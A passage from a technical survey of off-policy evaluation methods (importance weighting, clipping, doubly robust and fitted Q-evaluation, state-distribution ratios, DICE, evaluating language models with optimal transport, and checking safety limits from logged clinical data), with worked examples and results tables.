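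The analyst has to estimate the ratio, and errors in that estimate add bias. For a yes-or-no outcome, averaging the weights within each outcome group of the same logs exactly reproduces the ordinary estimate. Any gain has to come from smoothing the weights across similar values when the outcome can take many.

### Tests of the 2026 estimators

*Kernel weighted importance sampling* divides each weight by the average weight of similar patients, where self-normalising divides by the average over everyone. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, define the estimate as

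$$\frac1n\sum_i r_iw_i\Big/\frac{\sum_jk_h(s_i,s_j)\,w_j}{\sum_jk_h(s_i,s_j)},$$

where $k_h$ measures how similar two patients are and the bandwidth $h$ sets how widely the average reaches. A very large bandwidth gives the self-normalised estimate. With a very small one, each weight is divided by itself, and the result is the plain average of the logged rewards, which estimates the behaviour policy's value.

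They tested the method on ten public classification datasets. The action was a guess at the label. The reward was 1 for a correct guess, with a 10% chance of being flipped. They varied which labels the logging policy got wrong and how random it was, and in some tests they computed the weights from the wrong logging probabilities. The table gives the range of average errors across datasets.

| Test | Ordinary | Clipped | Self-normalised | Kernel |
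|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities, nine datasets | 0.033–0.074 | 0.033–0.070 | 0.032–0.064 | 0.031–0.064 |
| Wrong probabilities, seven datasets | 0.29–1.64 | 0.24–1.64 | 0.13–0.17 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Correct probabilities, continuous reward, one dataset | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.065 |

When the probabilities were correct, the choice of estimator made little difference. When they were wrong, the kernel method had the lowest error on six of the seven datasets, and ordinary weighting once gave an estimate of 20.67 for a reward that cannot exceed 1. Clipping changed nothing on that dataset, presumably because no weight reached the cap. An estimator with small errors could still have unreliable intervals. On one dataset, even with correct probabilities, the intervals around the self-normalised estimate contained the true value on average at most 29% of the time in every group of tests.

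The pull towards the logged average matters most when the two policies differ greatly. In the referral example, the doctors' cost is 0.01 and the protocol's is 0.3, so a bandwidth that is too small would hide nearly all of the harm. Spear and colleagues choose the bandwidth by how well it predicts the weights, which they acknowledge is only indirectly related to the estimate's accuracy.

The method in *From Weighting to Modeling* (Zhu, 2026) avoids dividing by small probabilities. It multiplies each logged reward by the evaluation policy's probability for that action, fits a smooth curve to the results as a function of the logging probability, and adds up the curve's values over all the actions. The bound on the bias shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ and grows with the number of actions.

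Zhu tested the new method on nine classification datasets, with 500 simulated sets of logs for each of 20 random splits. Its root mean squared error was lower than that of ordinary weighting on eight datasets (for example, 0.036 against 0.070 on a dataset of letters) and slightly higher on the ninth (0.238 against 0.233). When Zhu added random noise to the logging probabilities, the error on the letters dataset rose to 0.319 with ordinary weighting but stayed about the same, at 0.034, with the new method.

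These tests suit the method because Zhu drew the logging probabilities at random, with no systematic relation to the rewards. The true curve was therefore nearly flat, and noise in the probabilities could do little damage. Doctors, by contrast, avoid an action for reasons connected with its outcome. In a separate simulation where the logging policy favoured the worst actions, the new method still had a much lower error than ordinary weighting (0.164 against 0.492), but its bias was −0.07.

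Li's benchmark covers five datasets and gives every action a logging probability of at least 0.02, so no weight exceeds 50. With this limit, clipping had no effect, and the switching estimator was identical to the doubly robust one in 96.6% of the settings. When Li lowered the minimum probability to 0.005, which allows weights of up to 200, clipping reduced the median relative error from 0.111 to 0.090. Even with weights limited to 50, self-normalising reduced the average error from 0.057 to 0.042 on the two datasets with known true values. Estimators that use an outcome model reached about 0.03.

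### Choosing a cap without looking at the answer

In the referral example, the expected clipped cost is one hundredth of the cap for any cap up to 30. A cap of 20 gives 0.20 and a cap of 5 gives 0.05, so an analyst who tries several caps can get an estimate below almost any limit. Tuning the cap to minimise an error estimated from the outcomes is less blatant but has a similar weakness, because clipping the fallback's weight appears to add no bias if the logs contain no harm after the fallback.

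The cap should therefore not depend on the outcomes. Liu, Qin and colleagues' threshold meets this condition, since their formula uses the policies, the states, the logged treatments and the number of logs, but no outcomes. The same reasoning gives a rule for clipping when outcomes lie between 0 and 1, which is to choose the cap $M$ that minimises

$$\big(1-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\min(w,M)]\big)^2+\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[\min(w,M)^2\big].$$

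The first term is the square of the largest possible bias, which occurs if all the removed weight belongs to outcomes of 1. The second is an upper bound on the variance. For single decisions with known policies, the analyst can calculate both expectations by summing over every action in each logged state, including actions that never appear in the logs. In the example, this gives a cap of 15 for 100 logs and 27 for 1,000, with root mean squared errors of 0.21 and 0.09. Capping at the 99th percentile of the observed weights is common but would be erratic here, because referrals make up 1% of decisions and the percentile could be either 0.707 or 30.

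It is best to write down the clipping rule before anyone links the outcomes to the weights, apply the same rule to every candidate policy, and show how the estimate changes over a range of caps. It is also best to report the removed weight, $1-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\min(w,M)]$, next to the estimate, because clipping can understate the expected cost by at most this amount when the cost is at most 1. With 100 logs and a cap of 15, the expected cost estimate and the removed weight are both 0.15. Even ignoring sampling error, the expected cost could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.30, so a clinic with a limit of 0.2 could not yet call the protocol safe.

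## Value models and state-distribution ratios in place of trajectory weights

Clipping and the other adjustments do not remove the basic difficulty that a trajectory's weight is a product with one factor per decision. If the process is Markov, an analyst can avoid that product by modelling the future return from each state-action pair, or by estimating how often the evaluation policy would visit each pair. Both approaches can need far fewer logs over a long horizon, but they rely on fitted models, whose errors are harder to detect than large weights.

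### Fitted Q-evaluation

The *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the evaluation policy from then on. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')\;\Big|\;s,a\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An analyst cannot fit $Q$ by ordinary regression, because the logs don't contain the returns that the evaluation policy would have earned. *Fitted Q-evaluation*, which Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) proposed in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, gets around this with a series of regressions:

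1. Start with a model $Q_0$ that predicts zero everywhere.
2. For each logged transition $(s,a,r,s')$, compute the target $y=r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s')\,Q_{k-1}(s',a')$.
3. Fit a regression of $y$ on the state and action, and call the result $Q_k$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then average $\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\,Q_K(s,a)$ over the starting states.

With a fixed horizon and no discounting, the number of rounds equals the horizon.

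Suppose the blood-pressure clinic's records distinguish a high reading from a reading in range. After a high reading, raising the dose brings the pressure into range by the next visit 80% of the time, and keeping the dose does so 30% of the time. After a reading in range, the pressure stays there 90% of the time whatever the doctor does. The doctors raise 20% of doses in both states. A new protocol would raise the dose after every high reading and otherwise keep it. With plenty of data, the regressions give these predictions for the protocol:

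| Round | Months in range after a high reading | Months in range after a reading in range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 2.68 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 5.35 |

The 1.68 in round 2 is the sum of 0.8 for the coming month and $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.8=0.88$ for the month after, which uses the predictions from round 1. Among six-visit records that begin with a high reading, only about 4% match the protocol at every visit, and importance weighting over whole trajectories would give all the others a weight of zero. Fitted Q-evaluation learns from every visit at which the doctor's action matched the protocol, even if the actions at the same patient's other visits did not. It also does not need the doctors' action probabilities.

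For costs whose discounted total is at most $\bar C$, Le and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds, with high probability,

$$\big|\hat V-V(\pi_e)\big|\le\frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\Big(\sqrt{\beta}\,(2\delta+\varepsilon)+\frac{2\gamma^{K/2}\bar C}{(1-\gamma)^{1/2}}\Big).$$

The sampling error $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, and the last term vanishes as the number of rounds grows. The term $\delta$ is the error of the model family's best fit to the worst-case target in step 2, and more data do not reduce it. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much more often a state and action could occur under any sequence of policies than in the logs.

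If no state can become more than $L$ times as common as it is in the logs, and the behaviour policy takes every action with probability above $1/M$, then $\beta$ is at most $LM$. An action with a logged probability of 1% therefore contributes a factor of $\sqrt{100}=10$ to the error bound once, whereas a trajectory weight can be multiplied by 100 at every decision. The error bound is still loose. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=4$ and $\delta=0.01$, it allows an error of 1.2 even with unlimited data, while the total discounted cost is at most 10 if each step costs at most 1.

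The coefficient $\beta$ can also be enormous. Le and colleagues mention the "combination lock", a problem in which only one sequence of actions leads to the end. If the behaviour policy chooses at random between two actions at each step, about one in a million trajectories reaches the end of a 20-step lock, and fitted Q-evaluation needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

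The method was compared with per-decision weighting and two doubly robust estimators for estimating safety cost. In a small grid world, where the cost was falling into a hole, it performed about as well as the doubly robust estimators. In a car-racing simulation with images as states, about 1,500 trajectories and up to 1,000 steps per episode, it was much more accurate than all three. The racing logs came from random variations on a single trained driving policy, so the result does not show how accurate the method would be for actions missing from the logs.

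### The doubly robust estimator

*Doubly robust* estimation uses importance weights to correct a model's errors. For a single decision, the estimate from one record is

$$\hat V(s)+\rho\,\big(r-\hat R(s,a)\big),\qquad \hat V(s)=\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s)\,\hat R(s,a'),$$

where $\hat R$ is the model's predicted reward. If the model is right, its errors average zero for every action, so wrong weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the weighted errors add back exactly what the model missed.

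In the single-visit example, the protocol raises 80% of doses. Raised doses always succeed and unchanged ones succeed half the time, so the protocol's true value is 0.9. Suppose a model is right about unchanged doses but predicts a success rate of 0.7 for raised ones. Used alone, the model gives an estimate of $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.7=0.66$. The table shows the expected doubly robust estimate with correct weights and with weights from an analyst who believes the doctors raise 10% of doses when they raise 20%.

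| | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong model | 0.90 | 1.14 |

The bias is the average product of the two errors, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[(\hat\rho-\rho)(r-\hat R)]$. Here it is $0.2\times(8-4)\times(1-0.7)=0.24$. The bias is therefore very small when both errors are small, but when both are large, the estimated success rate can exceed 100%.

Even a mediocre model reduces the variance, because the weights multiply the model's errors instead of the full rewards. With ten logs and correct weights, the standard error is 0.49 with ordinary weighting, 0.16 with the wrong model and 0.04 with the correct one.

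Jiang and Li extended the estimator to sequences by treating each decision as a one-step problem whose reward includes the estimate for the rest of the trajectory:

$$\hat V_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma\hat V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $\hat V(s_t)$ is the model's average prediction under the evaluation policy. The calculation starts from $\hat V_{H+1}=0$ and works backwards. If the ratios are correct and $\hat Q$ comes from separate records, the estimate is unbiased however poor $\hat Q$ is. Setting $\hat Q$ to zero gives the per-decision estimator.

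The recursion multiplies $\hat V_{t+1}$ by $\rho_t$, so the product of ratios is still there. Jiang and Li's formula for the variance, given everything before decision $t$, is

$$\mathrm{Var}[V(s_t)]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\rho_t\Delta_t\mid s_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r_t)\big]+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{t+1})\big],$$

where $\Delta_t=\hat Q-Q$ is the model's error. A perfect model removes the second term only. In the earlier 20-step example, where the squared ratio averages 1.64 per decision, suppose that each reward has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Even with a perfect model, one logged trajectory gives an estimate with a variance of about $50{,}700\,\sigma^2$, compared with $20\,\sigma^2$ for a trajectory from the evaluation policy. Jiang and Li show that this remaining variance is unavoidable for an unbiased estimator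 if the analyst assumes nothing about how one step relates to the next.

Extreme weights also weaken the doubly robust estimate's protection against a wrong model. Suppose that at the clinic for frail patients, where the protocol would increase referrals from 1% to 30%, every referral has a cost of 1 but the model predicts 0.1. The model alone gives the protocol a cost of 0.03, when the true cost is 0.30. In the 60% of 50-log samples that contain no referral, the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate stays at 0.03. With one referral the estimate jumps to 0.57, and with two it is 1.11. The estimate is right on average over many samples, but its most likely value is a tenth of the true cost.

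### State-distribution ratios

A ratio for each state and action can replace the product over the whole trajectory. Let $D_e(s,a)$ be the share of the evaluation policy's visits that fall on state $s$ and action $a$, counting later visits for less:

$$D_e(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. If $D_b(s,a)$ is the share of logged decisions with that state and action, then

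$$(1-\gamma)\,V(\pi_e)=\sum_{s,a}D_e(s,a)\,r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{D_b}\big[\omega(s,a)\,r\big],\qquad \omega(s,a)=\frac{D_e(s,a)}{D_b(s,a)}.$$

Here $\omega$ is the state-distribution ratio extended to state-action pairs. The return is now a weighted average over single decisions, and two patients in the same state who receive the same treatment have the same weight, whatever happened to them before.

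The action probabilities do not determine $\omega$, because it also depends on where the policy's actions lead. But it has to satisfy a *flow equation*. Every visit to a state is either the start of a trajectory or follows an earlier visit, so

$$D_e(s',a')=\pi_e(a'\mid s')\Big[(1-\gamma)\,d(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}D_e(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\Big],$$

where $d$ is the distribution of starting states and $D_e=\omega D_b$. For the two-state clinic, it is simplest to take the long-run limit, in which the starting state no longer matters. The doctors' patients then have high readings at 20% of visits, and under the protocol this falls to 11.1%.

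| State and action | Share of logged decisions | Share under the protocol | State-distribution ratio | Action ratio $\pi_e/\pi_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, raise | 4% | 11.1% | 2.78 | 5 |
| High, keep | 16% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| In range, keep | 64% | 88.9% | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| In range, raise | 16% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Weighting the logged rewards by $\omega$ gives 0.889, the share of months in range under the protocol. The largest ratio is 2.78 no matter how long the patients are followed, while the weight of a six-visit trajectory can reach $5^6=15{,}625$.

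The method still requires support. If the doctors never raised the dose after a high reading, $D_b$ would be zero where $D_e$ is 11.1%, and the ratio would be undefined. Weak support also remains a problem, though it no longer compounds. If the frail patients' condition doesn't depend on past referrals, the second moment of the weights stays at 9.5 regardless of the number of visits.

To estimate $\omega$ from logs, analysts use the fact that the flow equation implies

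$$\mathbb{E}_{D_b}\big[\omega(s,a)\{f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',a')\}\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s_1,a_1)\big]$$

for any function $f$, where $a'$ and $a_1$ are actions drawn from the evaluation policy. Many methods fit the ratio together with a second model, the critic, that searches for the $f$ with the largest violation. They can fail if the critic is too simple to find the violations that matter.

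Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) avoid the critic in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*. Their method, FORE, puts the current ratio into the right-hand side of the flow equation, fits a new ratio to the result and repeats. Each round, if computed exactly, multiplies the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true ratio by at most $\gamma$. The fitted version converges if the model family contains the true ratio, coverage is adequate and some technical conditions hold.

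An estimated ratio can also replace the trajectory weights in a doubly robust estimate:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s_1,a_1)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D_b}\big[\hat\omega(s,a)\{r+\gamma\hat Q(s',a')-\hat Q(s,a)\}\big].$$

The estimator's error is at most a constant times the product of the errors in the ratio and in the Q-function. An accurate estimate of one can therefore still compensate for error in the other, without multiplying ratios over time.

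### A training shortcut that breaks the flow equation

DICE (distribution correction estimation) methods find a good policy and its state-distribution ratio in the same optimisation. This helps under a cost limit, because we can use the ratio to estimate each candidate policy's cost. The optimisation uses a number $\nu(s)$ for each state to enforce the flow equation. Recent versions train more stably on large problems by taking a *semi-gradient*, which ignores how a change in $\nu$ affects the next state's value.

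Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this shortcut changes what the method estimates. With the next state's value held fixed, training chooses $\nu(s)$ separately in each state to minimise

$$\nu(s)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-\nu(s)}{\alpha}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how closely the policy must stay to the logged data and $f^*$ is a convex function. The method's weight $w(s,a)$ is the derivative of $f^*$ at the point in brackets. Setting the derivative with respect to $\nu(s)$ to zero therefore gives

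$$\sum_a\pi_b(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)=1\quad\text{in every state.}$$

The action ratio $\pi_e/\pi_b$ has this property, but a state-distribution ratio averages to $D_e(s)/D_b(s)$ in each state, which is 0.56 for high readings at the clinic. The shortcut therefore corrects the actions but leaves the mix of states as it was in the logs.

In the last column of the clinic table, those weights put 20% of visits at a high reading. Under the protocol, only $0.2\times0.2+0.8\times0.1=12\%$ of patients from such a mix would have a high reading at the next visit, so the weights violate the flow equation. If each visit with a high reading has a cost of 1, the estimated cost per visit is 0.20, but the true cost is 0.11. The estimate would instead be too low for a policy that led patients into dangerous states more often than the doctors do.

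Kim and colleagues repair the estimate by keeping the per-action weights and solving a second problem for the missing state ratio, $D_e(s)/D_b(s)$, with the flow equation as a constraint. Multiplying the per-action weights by this state ratio gives a valid ratio. They use an extra model to estimate an average inside a convex function, because replacing that average with a single logged transition would bias the result.

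They tested the repair on simulated walking and running robots by estimating the discounted returns of policies learned with the semi-gradient method. The table gives the root mean squared errors, with DualDICE, an established ratio estimator, for comparison.

| Estimator | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action weights | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| Repaired weights | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
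| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |

These are errors in reward, but the same weights would be used to estimate cost, and Kim and colleagues report that a learner using the unrepaired weights fails to keep its policies within the cost limit. Users of software from this family can check for the fault by averaging the weights over the logged actions in each state or group of similar states. If the average is 1 everywhere even though the two policies should lead to different states, the weights are probably per-action corrections.

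### Calibrating the ratios

Estimated ratios may rank state-action pairs correctly but have the wrong size. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) presents a method for correcting this. It calls a ratio calibrated if, among all pairs with the same estimated ratio, applying the flow equation once returns that ratio on average. The method finds a non-decreasing curve that maps the original estimates to calibrated ones, so it can shrink or stretch the ratios but can't reverse their order.

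A calibrated ratio can still be inaccurate. An estimate that assigns 1 to every state and action is calibrated, because the true ratio also averages 1 over the logs, but it contains no information about the evaluation policy. The error bound therefore has two terms, each divided by $1-\gamma$. One is the calibration error, and the other is the error that would remain after the best possible transformation of the estimate.

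In 960 comparisons on simulated robots, calibration reduced the average error in the policy's estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71. On a pole-balancing task, it reduced the error from 0.176 to 0.110. But the error rose by 16.8% when the original weights had an effective sample size below about a tenth of the data. On the robots, calibration also increased the error of FORE, which had been the most accurate of the four estimators, from 0.465 to 1.03. Calibration therefore helps most when the estimator is poor but the data are reasonable, and it is least reliable when the policies differ greatly.

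### Extrapolation to actions nobody logged

Value models replace variance with extrapolation as the main danger. Step 2 of fitted Q-evaluation predicts the value of the action that the evaluation policy would take in the next state. If the data contain no examples of that action in similar states, the regression still produces a prediction, which depends on the form of the model. Later rounds then use that prediction to estimate the values of earlier states.

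Suppose the doctors at the second clinic never refer anyone. Patients have a 2% risk of falling after a visit where the doctor keeps the dose unchanged, but a 10% risk while they wait for a specialist. A model trained only on visits with unchanged doses might predict 2% in both cases. Over five visits, it would predict 0.10 falls per patient under the protocol, but the true figure is $5\times(0.7\times0.02+0.3\times0.10)=0.22$. Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal the error, because these contain no referrals either.

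The checks on importance weights do not apply to fitted Q-evaluation, which has no weights. Its estimates may look smooth and precise whether they come from 50 logs or 50,000, and resampling the logs would show little variation if every resample leads to the same extrapolation. A doubly robust correction can't reveal the extrapolation error because it uses only the model's errors on logged actions. The earlier check for unsupported actions still works if the analyst applies it to the state-action pairs whose values are predicted in step 2. The analyst can also fit several kinds of model and treat disagreement between them as a warning, though they may agree only because they extrapolate in the same way.

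One version of FORE builds this check into the estimate. It trains a classifier to recognise pairs that the logs cover and follows the evaluation policy only until the first uncovered pair. At the clinic without referrals, with a discount factor of 0.9, this leaves 19% of the policy's discounted visits. The method reports that share with the estimate, so the reader knows the other 81% depends on assumptions. In simulations with missing support and 10,000 transitions, van der Laan and Kallus found a median error of 0.032 in this partial ratio. The median error for a clipped ratio was 0.626, but that ratio was not designed to estimate the same quantity.

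Fitted Q-evaluation can fail even when the logs cover everything and the model family contains the true Q-function. Suppose state A always leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so the true value is zero. A model with one coefficient $\theta$ predicts $\theta$ in A and $2\theta$ in B, which is exactly right when $\theta=0$. If 90% of logged transitions start in A and $\gamma=0.9$, least squares multiplies the coefficient in each round by

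$$0.9\times\frac{0.9\times1\times2+0.1\times2\times2}{0.9\times1^2+0.1\times2^2}=1.52.$$

Any error in the starting value grows more than 4,000-fold in 20 rounds, because the regression is fitted mostly to state A while its targets depend on the prediction for state B. A policy that starts in A spends only 10% of its discounted time there. When the regression is weighted by the state-distribution ratio, each round multiplies the error by 0.92, so it shrinks toward zero.

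Van der Laan and Kallus show the same failure in a problem with continuous states and actions. With 10,000 transitions, fitted Q-evaluation with a linear model had a root mean squared error of about 41,800, even though the model family contained the true Q-function. Weighting the regressions by FORE's estimated ratio reduced the error to 0.052. The usual guarantees for fitted Q-evaluation exclude such cases by assuming *Bellman completeness*, which means that the family can fit the targets in step 2 no matter which of its members produced them. This assumption corresponds to $\delta=0$ in the bound above.

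Every algorithm needs some assumption of this kind. Wang, Foster and Kakade proved that evaluating a policy can require a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even if every policy's value is a linear function of known features and the logs cover all the features well. Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) then gave an example in the discounted setting, with only two states and one feature, where even unlimited data are not enough.

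Fitted Q-evaluation can fail even when its model can represent the true values exactly and the logs cover the model's only feature. Suppose state A gives no reward and leads to state B, which gives an unknown reward $r$ at every step forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, B is worth $10r$ and A is worth $9r$, so a model that predicts $\theta$ in B and $0.9\theta$ in A is exactly right when $\theta=10r$. If the logs contain only transitions from A, they give no information about $r$. Fitted Q-evaluation then computes the target $0.9\theta$ for A, which the model already predicts, so it returns the starting value of $\theta$ with zero regression error.

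Foster and colleagues (2021) proved a related result for finding a good policy rather than evaluating one. The number of samples may have to grow with the number of states, even when the data cover states and actions well and the family of functions being considered contains the true value function.

### Language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a response is a long sequence of actions. The importance weight of a response is the product, over all its tokens, of the evaluation model's probability divided by the behaviour model's, so long responses can have extreme weights even when the two models are similar. Companies that offer models only through an online interface often don't release these probabilities.

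Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, study a common situation in which people have rated an older model's responses and the developer wants to know how they would rate a newer model's. The newer model can generate responses, but nobody has rated them. A cheap automatic judge can score both sets, with errors. The method starts from the judge's average score $\hat g$ on the $N$ new responses and corrects it with the judge's errors on the $n$ old ones:

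$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(g^*(z_i)-\hat g(z_i)\big),$$

where $z_i$ and $\tilde z_j$ are old and new prompt-response pairs and $g^*$ is the human rating. This has the same form as a doubly robust estimate, but the weights do not come from probabilities. A separate model converts each pair into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together. *Optimal transport* then finds the weights on the old responses that make them match the new ones at the lowest total distance.

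Because the weights are not fixed in advance, the match with the smallest total distance sends each new response to its nearest rated one, and $w_i$ is the share of new responses matched to response $i$. In practice, Xiang and colleagues add a smoothing term that spreads the matches over several neighbours. The weights always sum to 1, so the correction cannot vanish for lack of total weight, as it often does when nearly all importance weights are close to zero.

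This approach assumes that the old responses cover the region of embeddings where the new ones fall, and that the judge makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings. The error bound also depends on how many dimensions the embeddings actually vary over. If they vary over ten, one term in the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/10}$, where $n$ is the number of ratings, so halving that term takes about 1,000 times as many ratings.

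Xiang and colleagues simulated new responses that differed from the old ones by one, two and three units in the direction that affected quality. Responses to a given prompt had a standard deviation of 0.5. Under a normal approximation, the second moment of the importance weights is about 55 for a shift of one unit, 9 million for two and $4\times10^{15}$ for three. The transport method had a lower error than importance weighting, doubly robust estimation and an unweighted correction at all three shifts, though it needed more ratings at the largest. The embedding included the exact direction in which quality changed, which favoured the transport method.

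The experiment on real responses used human preferences from two public datasets and estimated how often people would prefer each target to a pool of opponents. The method combined the verdicts of language-model judges, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table shows the mean absolute error in the estimated win rate over ten repetitions.

| Estimator | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
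|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Unweighted correction | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| Optimal transport | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 |
| One large judge, no correction | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 |

The token probabilities were unavailable, so the importance weights came from a classifier trained to tell old responses from new ones. Part of the gap may reflect poor weight estimates rather than the weighting approach itself. The transport method's advantage for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also uncertain, since its errors in that test had a standard deviation of 0.077. With a simpler word-count embedding, the doubly robust estimator matched or slightly beat the transport method in two of four tests.

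The method covers only single responses, and Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. The method can also hide missing support. If the newer model produces a kind of harmful response that the older one never did, optimal transport still matches it to the nearest rated response, which may be harmless, and the weights still sum to 1. The distances between matched responses are more informative about this problem than the weights, and people can rate the new responses that are farthest from any old one.

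## Checking from logged data whether a policy keeps within its safety limit

Lee and colleagues argue that a safety check needs a more accurate estimate than ranking policies by reward does, because it compares the cost with a fixed limit. If a method underestimates every policy's return and cost by 40%, the policy with the highest estimated return still has the highest true return. But a policy that causes 0.08 falls per patient gets an estimate of 0.048 and passes a limit of 0.05.

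Harm is also usually rarer than success, so its rate takes more data to estimate with the same relative error. A clinic needs 100 patients treated under the policy to estimate a 50% success rate with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, but 9,900 to estimate a 1% harm rate with the same relative error. If the records come from a different policy, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the second moment of the importance weights.

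Lee and colleagues tested several learners on 10,000 small random decision problems with a cost limit of 0.1. One learner estimated the environment from the logs and computed the best policy for that estimate. With few logs, its policies greatly exceeded the limit when run, because it exploited state-action pairs whose estimates were very uncertain. Keeping the policy close to the logged data helped when the behaviour policy's cost was 0.09. When that cost was 0.11, only the learner that applied the limit to an upper bound on cost generally met it.

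### A record with no violations

Consider again the mask that forbids an action doctors take at 10% of visits. About 52 of 10,000 trajectories survive 50 decisions. They all have the same weight, so they are a plain random sample of what the masked policy would do. If none of them contains a violation, the estimated violation rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. With a true rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in 52 trajectories is $(1-p)^{52}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

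$$p=1-0.05^{1/52}=0.056.$$

The 10,000 records are therefore compatible with a violation rate as high as one trajectory in 18. When a sample of $n$ trajectories contains no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is roughly $3/n$.

To show that the rate is at most 1%, the clinic needs 299 survivors without a violation. At a survival rate of 0.515%, this takes about 58,000 logged trajectories on average, or about 64,000 for a 95% chance of getting enough survivors. If any survivor has a violation, the clinic needs more survivors.

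| Violations among the survivors | Survivors needed to show a rate of at most 1% | Logged trajectories needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 58,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 92,000 |
| 2 | 628 | 122,000 |

The clinic should choose the number of survivors in advance. If it keeps adding records until the test happens to pass, the 95% no longer holds.

A safe policy can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 0.5%, half of what is allowed, the chance that 299 trajectories contain no violation is 22%. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, it is 74%. Failure is therefore often due to too few trajectories rather than a dangerous policy.

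The calculation also limits only the share of trajectories with a violation, not the expected number of violations. If a patient can fall up to six times, a limit of 5.6% on the share of patients who fall allows an average of up to 0.34 falls per patient.

When the weights differ, an analyst can obtain an exact, unweighted sample from the evaluation policy by keeping each logged trajectory with probability $w/w_{\max}$, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. This keeps only one trajectory in $w_{\max}$ on average, so the clean record of 299 trajectories takes about $299\,w_{\max}$ logs. That is again 58,000 for the masked policy, with a weight of 194, and 38 million for the earlier 20-step example, with a largest weight of 127,482.

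Using Kish's effective sample size in the formula instead can put the upper limit below the true referral rate. For the earlier sample of 50 equally weighted logs without a referral, the limit would be 5.8%, although the protocol's true referral rate is 30%.

### Picking the policy that looks safest

All of this assumes the clinic tests one policy chosen beforehand. If it tests many policies and keeps the one with the lowest estimated cost, that estimate is too low on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Choosing the lowest estimate favours policies whose costs happened to be underestimated.

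Suppose 20 masked policies each have a true violation rate of 5%, and each leaves a different set of 52 survivors. Any one policy has a 7% chance of showing no violations among its survivors, but there is a 76% chance that at least one of the 20 shows none. If the policies share survivors, their errors are correlated and the second probability is lower.

One remedy is to make the test stricter for every candidate. With 20 candidates, dividing the 5% error rate by 20 raises the required number of clean survivors from 299 to 597. Another remedy is to split the logs, using one part to choose a candidate and the rest to test it. This keeps the requirement at 299 but leaves fewer records for the test.

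Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, give a guarantee that suits this problem. The user sets a minimum performance and an error rate, and the algorithm keeps the chance of returning a policy that performs below the minimum within that error rate. The guarantee therefore covers the search for a policy as well as the final estimate of its performance.

### Concentration bounds

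A *concentration inequality* limits how far a sample average is likely to be from its true mean. The simplest ones depend on the largest possible value, which is a problem for importance weights. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, reduce this dependence by capping each weighted return. For returns between 0 and 1, let $Y_i=\min(w_iG_i,c)$ and let $S^2$ be the sample variance of the $Y_i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's value is at least

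$$\frac1n\sum_iY_i-\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

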